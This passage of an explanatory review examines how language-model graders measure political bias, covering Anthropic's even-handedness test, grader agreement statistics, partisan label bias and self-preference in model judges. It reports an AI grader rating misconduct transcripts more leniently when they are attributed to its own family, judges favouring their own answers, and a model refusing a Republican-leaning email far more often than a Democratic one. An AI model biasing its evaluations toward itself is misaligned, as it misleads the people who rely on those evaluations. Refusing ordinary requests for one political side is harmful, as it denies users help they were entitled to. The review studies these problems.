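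Anthropic anticipated some of this and had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 grade a subsample of 250 prompts for each tested model. It then compared their verdicts on even-handedness with those of Sonnet 4.5:

| Second grader | Same verdict as Sonnet 4.5 | Cohen's kappa | Correlation of the models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 | above 0.99 |

Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that its results did not strongly depend on which model did the grading.

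Opus 4.1 is also a Claude model, so its agreement with Sonnet 4.5 does little to answer Hall's objection. GPT-5 is the more useful check because it comes from another company. The post reports the 92% agreement and the correlation of 0.86, but the kappa of 0.55, which suggests considerably weaker agreement, appears only in the repository.

### What 92% agreement amounts to

Most pairs in this test are even-handed, and kappa's correction for chance matters most when one label dominates like this. The repository gives the kappas straight after the agreement rates for even-handedness, and if they refer to that measure, the chance agreement follows from the formula given earlier:

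0.55 = (0.92 − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Solving this gives 0.37 / 0.45, or a chance agreement of about 82%.

The same figure indicates how often the graders found a problem. If each grader flags a share *f* of the pairs as uneven, they agree by chance on *f*² + (1 − *f*)² of them. For this to equal 82%, *f* must be about 10%. That is close to the 10.5% average failure rate in the published scores of the six models. For 1,000 pairs, the verdicts would look roughly like this:

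| | GPT-5: uneven | GPT-5: even-handed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: uneven | 59 | 40 | 99 |
| Sonnet 4.5: even-handed | 40 | 861 | 901 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The graders agree on 920 of the 1,000 pairs, but in 861 of those neither flags a problem. Each grader flags only about 60% of the pairs the other flags. So the 92% agreement is good evidence that both graders pass most pairs, but much weaker evidence that they detect the same bias.

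The graders may have flagged pairs at different rates. If Sonnet 4.5 flagged 13% of the pairs and GPT-5 flagged 6.5%, the agreement would still be 92% and kappa 0.55. GPT-5 would then have flagged 44% of the pairs Sonnet flagged, while Sonnet would have flagged 88% of the pairs GPT-5 flagged. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

At the published failure rates, 250 pairs from each of the six models would contain about 158 failures, 85 of them from Llama 4. The four best models together would contribute about 45 failures in their 1,000 pairs. The overall kappa is therefore weak evidence of how well the graders agree on the models that people most want to compare.

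Anthropic acknowledges that the verdicts are unbalanced and recommends the 85% agreement between people as a better benchmark than the raw percentages or the kappas. But unbalanced verdicts can also inflate agreement between people. If two people each flagged 20% of the pairs, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.53, almost the same as for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. If they each flagged only 10%, kappa would be 0.17. Anthropic doesn't report how often the human graders flagged a pair, so the comparison between 92% and 85% is hard to interpret.

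Agreement between people also doesn't address Hall's objection, which is about whether Claude's verdicts match those of people, particularly people on the side Claude might have treated unfairly. Anthropic had human graders for its similar exercise but reports only how often they agreed with one another.

### A correlation across six models

The correlation of 0.86 is between the overall scores that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave to the same six models. Because six is a very small sample, the usual 95% confidence interval (calculated with Fisher's transformation) runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

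Even this range is generous, because Llama 4 is an outlier. It scored 66% while the other five models scored between 89% and 97%, and one distant point can produce a high correlation almost by itself. If a grader gave Llama 4 the same 66% that Sonnet 4.5 did but reversed the order of the other five, so that GPT-5 got 97% and Gemini 89%, its scores would still correlate with Sonnet's at 0.90. A correlation of 0.86 is therefore no evidence that the graders ranked those five models alike.

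The graders also differed most about Llama 4. In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic's researchers report that they read the disputed pairs and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed two kinds of pair that Claude failed. In the first kind, one answer seemed helpful and neutral but avoided the task, for example by saying that the issue is complex and that people disagree. In the second, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive or better organised.

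Claude seems to have followed the instructions more closely on this point, since they explicitly ask the grader to compare evidence and persuasiveness. Both graders had the same written instructions, but they apparently disagreed about how much imbalance to tolerate before a pair no longer counted as even. This suggests that one grader was stricter than the other. Because the appendix doesn't say which political side got the weaker answers, the disagreement doesn't show whether either grader leans left or right.

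Anthropic also had token probabilities for Claude's verdicts but only the chosen option for GPT-5's, so it could not match the two graders' cut-offs exactly. For opposing perspectives, it lowered Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 before measuring agreement, to bring Claude's verdicts closer to GPT-5's. The agreement it found was therefore partly the result of its own adjustment, and it applies to a more sensitive version of the measure than the published one, which uses 0.5. Anthropic made no such change for even-handedness.

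### Why Claude's loss to two rivals matters

Sonnet 4.5 ranked Gemini and Grok above both Claude models. This is evidence against the simplest version of Hall's worry, in which the grader ranks models from its own family first. Anthropic published the result even though its own models did not come first, and it released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test with a different grader.

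Sonnet 4.5 ranked below Gemini and Grok in the published results, which limits how large any favouritism could be but doesn't rule out a smaller amount. If it had passed five percentage points too many of its own pairs (about 68 of 1,350), its proper score would be 89%, level with GPT-5. The results would then no longer support the claim that Claude is more even-handed than GPT-5.

If Claude's grades are biased towards Claude models, those models' scores should fall further than Gemini's and Grok's when GPT-5 grades instead. Anthropic reports that the gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, so neither Claude model's score moved as much as Llama's. That makes a very large bias towards Claude unlikely. The test is only partial, because a five-point shift in a subsample of 250 pairs would involve only 12 or 13 of them, and GPT-5's grades could also be biased, since it was one of the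 models tested.

None of these comparisons would reveal a leaning that GPT-5 and Claude share, so using a second model from another company cannot address that part of Hall's objection.

### The 2026 scores

Anthropic still grades this test with its own models. In September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) published with them reports results from the same 1,350-pair design, graded by "a Claude grader", but doesn't name the grading model. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, so the number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to about 23.

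Anthropic attributes the gain to requests for humorous political stories and for persuading the user of a position. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. A fall in refusals is easier to trust than a change in perceived persuasiveness, because readers of any political leaning can usually tell whether the model did the task.

A Claude grader is more reliable for comparing two Claude models, as here, than for comparing Claude with rivals, because a general tendency to favour Claude models should largely cancel out. However, the 98.3% cannot be compared directly with the 97% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in 2025. Anthropic notes that it routinely updates its evaluations, so results for older models differ from those in earlier system cards.

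The same system card also reports a direct test of whether Claude favours answers attributed to it. Anthropic showed Claude models transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading statements or unauthorised actions, and told them that either Claude or another leading model had produced the transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when it was told the transcript came from Claude. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this clearly, although the difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

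An effect of that size would barely alter most even-handedness scores. But the test measures only how a label changes the grade of a fixed text, so it would not detect a grader that favors Claude's style even when the answer has no label, a bias that self-preference researchers study. The transcripts were also unrelated to political balance, and Anthropic does not say whether Mythos 5.1 graded the even-handedness test.

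Scores have since come close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's midterms post in October gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scores of 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a website run largely by AI models. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that figure on the Anthropic pages it consulted.

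The website ran a small test with graders from outside Anthropic, using 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts. Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed each of them on 35. These results fit Anthropic's claim, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a rate of 99% from a noticeably lower one. A model that is even-handed in 92% of cases would pass all 36 about one time in twenty. The prompts also differed from Anthropic's, and both graders were again language models.

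The clearest finding of unequal treatment needed little judgment from a grader. The Stochastic Parrot asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for a Republican and a Democratic version of an email to a neighbour, ten times each. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once.

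## Political bias in model judges and annotators

Comparing graders with each other cannot reveal a leaning they share, so researchers look for political errors in other ways. Some alter one political detail in a text and check whether the label changes. Others test models on texts that people have already placed on the political spectrum.

### Party names change the label

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". They made five versions of each statement, one with no party name and one for each of four parties. Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Only the party name varied, so a systematic change in the labels had to come from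 it.

| Party named | Change in "positive" labels (percentage points) | Change in "negative" labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party also pushed labels towards "negative", but only slightly. These are the cautious estimates. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers allowed for differences between the statements, the effect of the Greens' name rose to 45.6 points, about twice its effect on human coders. The human coders did not react to the names of the two centre parties.

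Repeating the labelling would not have exposed the problem, because the Llama models gave almost identical labels in all ten runs. Comparing the labels with human coders' labels was more informative. GPT-4o agreed with the coders more when statements carried the Social Democrats' name (0.68 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) than when they carried the Freedom Party's (0.37).

Whether this counts as an error is debatable. A "modern" immigration policy may well mean something different for the Freedom Party than for the Greens, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that a party name can improve a label if the model's expectations of the party are correct. But if the task is to label the position in the text, a label that changes with the party name partly measures the party's reputation.

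Support for immigration usually counts as left, so the Greens' name moved labels to the left and the Freedom Party's moved them to the right. This pushes scores apart rather than shifting them all in the same direction. Answers about American politics often mention Democrats and Republicans, and a judge with this bias would rate a Democratic and a Republican essay as further apart than their arguments are. The four models are several generations old, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

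In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), positive or negative sentiment towards Democratic figures such as Joe Biden shifted the perceived ideology of news articles to the left, and sentiment towards Donald Trump shifted it to the right. This happened with both human experts and the GPT and Llama annotators, so checking the models against those experts would not have revealed it as an error.

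### Twenty-six models label the news

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the headlines and opening paragraphs of about 1,000 news articles from late 2025. The models placed each article on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The reference labels came from Ground News, a website that averages the ratings of three organisations that monitor media bias.

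On average, the models placed articles 0.26 of a step further left than Ground News did, and 24 of the 26 erred in that direction. Phi-3.5 was off by a full step, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.45, Grok 4 by 0.38 and GPT-4o by 0.07. Sakhawat and colleagues describe this as a "center-shift", in which models often call neutral articles left-leaning. Cautiously defaulting to "centre" explains only part of the shift. The reference labels average slightly right of centre, so a model that always answered "centre" would have erred to the left by 0.09.

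As with GPT-4.1 in Promptfoo's test, a left-leaning model did not necessarily treat left-leaning text as ordinary. If these models graded chatbot answers the same way, they would exaggerate any lean to the left in those answers.

A model's own political leaning also barely predicted its labelling errors. Grok 4 came closest to the economic centre on the Political Compass, yet its leftward error was larger than average. Across all the models, the correlation between economic leaning and labelling error on economic news was 0.065. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because nearly all the models had similar leanings.

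The best-known result of the audit is that models identified far-left content 19.2% of the time and far-right content only about 2.0%. Dividing the number of labels in each category by the 26 models shows how many articles lie behind these figures:

| Ground News label | Articles (approximate) | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 | 19.2% |
| Left | 55 | 42.4% |
| Lean left | 311 | 31.4% |
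| Centre | 353 | 47.6% |
| Lean right | 175 | 19.9% |
| Right | 130 | 25.5% |
| Far right | 28 | 2.1% |

The far-left figure is based on three articles. The models gave about 15 correct labels in each extreme category, out of 78 attempts on the far left and 728 on the far right. The gap between "left" and "right" is smaller but much better supported.

A tendency to avoid the extreme labels, combined with a general shift to the left, would be enough to produce these numbers, even if the models had no particular difficulty recognising far-right articles. Articles at the ends of the scale can only be misplaced towards the centre, so their average error shows their average placement. On average, the models put far-right articles about 1.1 steps right of centre and far-left articles about 1.7 steps left. The midpoint between those placements is 0.3 of a step left of centre, close to the overall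 shift of 0.26.

The reference labels have a serious weakness because Ground News rates publications rather than individual articles. Every article from a far-right outlet counts as far right, even a plain report about a storm, and a model that calls the report neutral is marked wrong, though it may be right. The three monitoring organisations also disagree about where some outlets belong, and part of the 0.26 could reflect where these organisations put the centre. Sakhawat and colleagues treat the labels as a benchmark for comparison rather than as the truth.

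Newer models can still disagree often with people about political bias in news. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), GPT-5 was given no worked examples and agreed with human annotators' labels 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34.

### A balance that does not exist

A judge that detects one side's slant more often than the other's can make a slanted model look balanced. Suppose a tested model gives 100 answers, of which 30 slant left, 20 slant right and 50 do neither. If the judge detects 60% of the left-slanting answers and 90% of the right-slanting ones, with no false positives, it counts 18 on each side.

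| | Actual answers | Share the judge catches | Answers the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant left | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Slant right | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Neither | 50 | | 64 |

The judge flags 18 of the model's 100 answers as slanting left and 18 as slanting right, although 30 actually slant left and 20 slant right. Rechecking only the 36 flagged answers would reveal no errors, because the judge labeled all of them correctly. Its errors are among the 64 answers it passed, where it missed 12 that slant left and two that slant right. A human check therefore has to include answers the judge did not flag.

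This judge does more damage if a developer uses it to train a model. If a model gave 20 slanted answers on each side, the judge would count 12 left and 18 right, making the model look right-leaning. If the developer then adjusted the model until the two counts matched, it would give three left-slanted answers for every two right-slanted ones.

The audit of news labels suggests that the imbalance can also be reversed, since the models recognised "left" articles more often than "right" ones. With the two rates swapped, the judge would report 27 left-slanted answers and 12 right-slanted ones, a gap of 15 instead of the true 10. If researchers know the rates from human labels, they can correct the counts in this simple case by dividing each one by its rate.

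### Stance classifiers and reward models

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, measured such gaps in stance classifiers by comparing how often a model recognised support, or opposition, in posts with known stances written in different styles. The models wrongly associated simple wording with support for marijuana. They also associated African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, but the effects of dialect were small overall, and text complexity made little difference on abortion.

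The five models in that study, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are small or old. Dialect should also matter less when a judge reads other models' answers, since chatbots mostly write standard English, but simplicity could still matter because some write more plainly than others.

Telling an annotator to adopt a political identity seems to have only a modest effect on its labels. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave models political personas and had them detect hate speech. The personas affected the results less than the size of the model and the group that the speech targeted. This is consistent with the audit's finding that a model's political leaning poorly predicts its labelling errors.

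A *reward model* is a judge that scores a language model's answers during training. Training pushes the language model towards answers that score well, so any political preference in the reward model can carry over to the language model that researchers later test.

In *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) examined existing reward models and trained new ones. The existing models, which Communications of the ACM lists as RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM, leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further left. The new models, trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, also tended to lean left. This could reflect the choice of facts in those datasets, and Fulay and colleagues themselves question how well the datasets represent truth.

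A judge that prefers left-leaning statements could still label them correctly, giving a left-leaning essay a high mark while identifying it as left-leaning. The preference matters more in tests where the judge picks the better of two political essays, such as Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

The preference can also come from the language model the judge was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten reward models and found that their values differed by base model. Those built on Llama favoured words related to "agency", and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to "communion". These categories are psychological, not political, but the finding shows how two judges with the same base model could share a bias that neither developer intended.

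### PoliticsBench and the missing zero

The judges in *PoliticsBench* score each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits, and a formula converts the scores into a position on a left-right scale. Five traits count towards the left: progress, egalitarianism, openness to difference, collective responsibility and nuanced pragmatism. Tradition, deference to authority, risk aversion, individual responsibility and moral certainty count towards the right. The formula subtracts 10 from each score, multiplies the result by a weight of about 1 (positive for left, negative for right) and adds everything up, for a total between −100 and +100.

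The test put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions and police cameras, with growing pressure to take a side. The researchers considered Grok-4.1 the rightmost of the three judges, GPT-4.1-mini the leftmost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet relatively centrist.

They inferred those positions from their own benchmark results, so the evidence that the judges differ politically comes from scores that model judges gave. The "centrist" Claude averaged +24.8 in the final results. Grok-4.1, like Claude, was both a judge and a tested model, but the paper discusses only Claude's double role.

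The control texts support two different zero points. One is the balanced text's score, +15.5. The other is −6.1, the midpoint between the left-leaning text (+50.1) and the right-leaning one (−62.3), which is the correct zero if those two texts are equally far from the centre.

| Tested model | Published score | Zero at the balanced text | Zero at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +38.6 | +23.1 | +44.7 |
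| Claude | +24.8 | +9.3 | +30.9 |
| Grok | −7.8 | −23.3 | −1.7 |

Claude's leftward lean is more than three times as large with one zero point as with the other. Grok could be clearly on the right or almost exactly in the centre, depending on the zero point. Grok's published average of −7.8 is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives −22.7 as well and Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that −7.8 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The seven models other than Grok lean left with either zero point.

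The paper concludes that model judges do not place neutrality exactly at the centre, but its formula could also explain the result. A balanced text will usually score high on nuanced pragmatism and low on moral certainty, and the formula counts both as left-leaning. Suppose the judges give a text 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and 10 for everything else. The total is 0.875 × 8 + 1 × 6 = +13, close to the +15.5 that the real text received, even though the judges in this example made no error.

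The tested models' scores contain the same effect. In the results for separate traits, nuance and certainty account for 6.7 points of Claude's total of +27.6. They account for 7.7 points of Grok's total of −17.8, mainly because its answers sounded so certain. Human raters using this formula would probably also score confident answers as more right-wing.

The paper proposes reversing the scale, so that the left is negative, to check for a bias towards higher numbers. This would not test much, because the judges score only the traits and the reversal would only change the sign of the total. The weights also add up to zero, so a judge that scores every trait too high by the same amount does not change the total.

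### How many opinions a panel contains

Three judges from three companies may provide much less than three independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much less with a standard formula:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, on questions for which the correct choice was known. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to only 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

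Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Errors correlated at 0.42 on average between leading models from different companies, and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. Weaker open-weight models made more distinctive mistakes, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. Despite this greater independence, the larger panel was slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok on their own (91.5% against 93.3%).

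*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also found that model judges tended to make the same mistakes. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. With errors this closely correlated, adding more models could not raise the equivalent number of independent judges above about 2.6.

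Neither study tested political judgments, and a leaning that every judge shared would not average out in a larger panel. *PoliticsBench* rightly looked for judges with different leanings and not just different makers, but confirming that their leanings differed would have required a measure that did not come from model judges.

### A model judge that passed several checks

*Poli-Bias* gives the best evidence that a model judge can support a political finding. It covers seven open-weight models and 5,600 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair concern the same fictional violation of international law, but the two countries swap the roles of aggressor and target. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or real ones without a recent dispute. The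 difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

The second judge, GLM-4.7, scored every tested model 1.52 to 2.17 points higher on the conflict and tension pairs than the first judge did. But the two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.93, and their scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons. The equation for a score implies this pattern when judges differ mainly in their general shift.

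Two people scored 50 pairs, of which 25 were drawn at random. On those, kappa was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between Claude and the people. The other 25 were pairs on which Claude and GLM-4.7 had disagreed most. On these, kappa was 0.67 between the two people but only 0.24 between Claude and the people. People could therefore score fairly consistently even where the model judges disagreed. Their scores mostly fell between Claude's and GLM's, which suggests that Claude was too lenient and GLM too strict.

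One check did not need a judge. In some tasks the tested models rated the severity of a violation from 1 to 10, and a simple program could extract the number. Swapping the countries changed that rating by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.22 points for the others. The change was larger for countries in conflict or tension in all seven models.

The researchers tested whether the judges reacted to particular countries by replacing names, capitals, leaders and well-known places with neutral labels such as "Country X". Claude could then identify both countries in only about 10% of the conflict pairs. Claude's scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional ones, so knowing the countries accounted for about 0.20 points on the 15-point scale.

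Masking had a larger effect on which country Claude judged the answers to favour. Among the pairs it judged to favour one side, Israel was the favoured country in 78% with names visible and 50% with names hidden. The share fell from 79% to 54% for the United States and from 82% to 72% for Ukraine. Of 24 countries, 11 moved closer to an even split. Claude may have relied on expectations about these countries, or masking may have removed facts it needed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

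Claude's judgments of how unequally a model treated two countries were more robust than its judgments of which country benefited. This matters for measuring political leaning, which requires judging whether a model favors the left or the right. Given the Austrian results, researchers could at least mask the party names in political essays. They could easily grade the answers a second time with "Party A" and "Party B" in place of "Democrats" and "Republicans" to find out how much of a score depends on the names.

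## Self-preference in model judges

Masking party names removes one clue that can sway a judge. The writing itself may be another, because a judge may score an answer differently when it wrote that answer.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own output, or output from its model family, higher than equally good output from other models. It is one source of the special treatment in the equation for a score. The "equally good" condition makes self-preference hard to establish. A judge may score its own answers highly because they are the best, because it gives everyone high marks, or because it favors long answers or a style that it happens to write in.

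Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tried to separate these explanations in a medical test. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that same answer. Four of the eight judges show why the choice of measure matters:

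| Judge | Rivals' answers it ranked below its own | Its score for its own answer minus the other judges' score (0–5 scale) | Places its own answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | 0.73 |

Opus ranked its own answers above nearly every rival's, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so its 99.4% mostly reflects answers that the whole panel liked. Qwen lost most of its comparisons but still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, which is consistent with a strict judge that prefers its own work. Ranks avoid the effects of strictness and leniency because a judge can't rank every model first.

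All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. They also ranked an answer about 1.31 places higher if it was twice as long. But length doesn't seem to explain the self-preference, because the judges favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual.

This test is weak because its baseline is other models' judgments. If Sol were right about its own answers and the other seven judges were wrong, it would still appear to have gained 2.94 places. Doctors' ratings could show which judges were right, but the researchers had not finished collecting them.

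### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an early test of whether model judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then compared pairs of summaries. In one task they picked the better summary, and in another they tried to identify their own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries by more than their quality justified. Human readers chose them over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%, a much smaller margin than GPT-4 gave itself.

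Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Across the trained models, the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text. They acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. When they swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their name on one set of articles, but the swap made no clear difference on the other set.

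The rival explanation is that judges favour familiar text. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model, and is low when the model would have predicted most of the words. Wataoka and colleagues, as summarised by Ansari and colleagues, found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than human readers did. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so it could score well even if the model could not identify its author.

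If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, using a judge from another company solves the problem. It may not if the cause is familiarity, because a judge will then favour any text that resembles its own, including text from a rival model trained on similar data.

The evidence on whether judges favour related models is mixed. In the medical test, judges moved their family's answers up by 1.27 places, about as much as their own, but the family average includes their own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' choices with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 percentage points but disfavoured those of GPT-4, an older model from the same company, by 7 points.

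### Human scores as the baseline

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to account for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained annotators rated the same answers. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in words is:

judge's score = judge's usual level + sensitivity × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers + adjustment for the criterion + noise

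The judge's usual level accounts for leniency, and the human score accounts for real quality. The bonus is whatever remains when the judge scores its own answers. In the paper's illustration, the judge's sensitivity to the human score is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 in a set where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so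 self-preference could determine which of them ranked higher.

The method assumes that the human ratings measure quality without bias and that, apart from self-preference, judges have the same tastes as people. If a judge likes long answers more than people do but writes short ones, the regression could fail to detect its self-preference. Adding a control for length barely changed the estimates, which suggests that length was not a serious problem.

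Noise in the human ratings is a bigger concern. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. A regression gives a noisy measure of quality too little weight, so some of the real quality of a strong model's answers can be counted as part of the bonus. This might explain part of the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the stronger models. It is less likely to explain the family result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of weaker Claude models.

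### How much survives a control

A judge can choose its own bad answer because it wrote the answer, or because it can't tell that the answer is bad. The second explanation is especially plausible for questions that the judge itself got wrong. To test this explanation, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to choose it over a better one. They then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question in place of the judge's, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

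On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave 62.0% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 42.7% to other models' wrong answers. The 19.3-point difference is self-preference, and the rest is poor judgment that benefits any model's wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave 35.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers, but only 0.3 points of that was self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons in reruns of four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. In a rerun using the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's preference reversed. On one set of articles, it gave its own inferior summaries 47.2% of its vote and other models' inferior summaries 70.0%. This comparison used 104 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

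The 10.4% figure is an average, and results differed widely between tasks. The control removed almost 99% of the effect on one set of maths problems, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about truthfulness. Political essays have no answer key, so they probably resemble the last two tasks more than maths. The comparison answers may also have come from models related to the judge, in which case the control would have removed some of the judge's preference for its own family along with the effect of poor judgment.

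Some researchers have used model judges to decide whether answers are equally good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's score for its own answer with a "gold judgment" of the same answer, and Roytburg and colleagues' rerun took those judgments from a majority vote of three language models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, kept only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Human experts agreed with the resulting classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. That may be good enough for practical questions, such as the one in the set about cleaning a showerhead. For political essays, the method would be circular again, because the two judges might share a political leaning.

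### What an authorship label does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used selections of story elements instead of written stories, so no judge could favour its own writing style. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a list of 200, and the same ten models rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

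Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this came from differences in quality. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others, but nearly every other judge also ranked them near the top. With controls for quality and strictness, and without two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, self-preference was effectively zero (0.003 points).

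The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or "another language model", with half of the labels false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The selection's true source changed scores by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Six judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other".

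A repeat with research proposals found a smaller effect on the overall score, about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so a label does not always favour the supposed author.

In the medical test, by contrast, revealing the authors reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. The labels may explain the difference. The medical researchers gave the models' names, and a judge may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself as readily as the words "your own". The format may also matter, since the medical judges ranked eight answers side by side instead of rating one at a time. Hiding the author is still sensible, but the medical judges strongly favoured their own answers even without names, so the style or choice of content seems to be enough to produce self-preference in ordinary prose.

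### From quality to political slant

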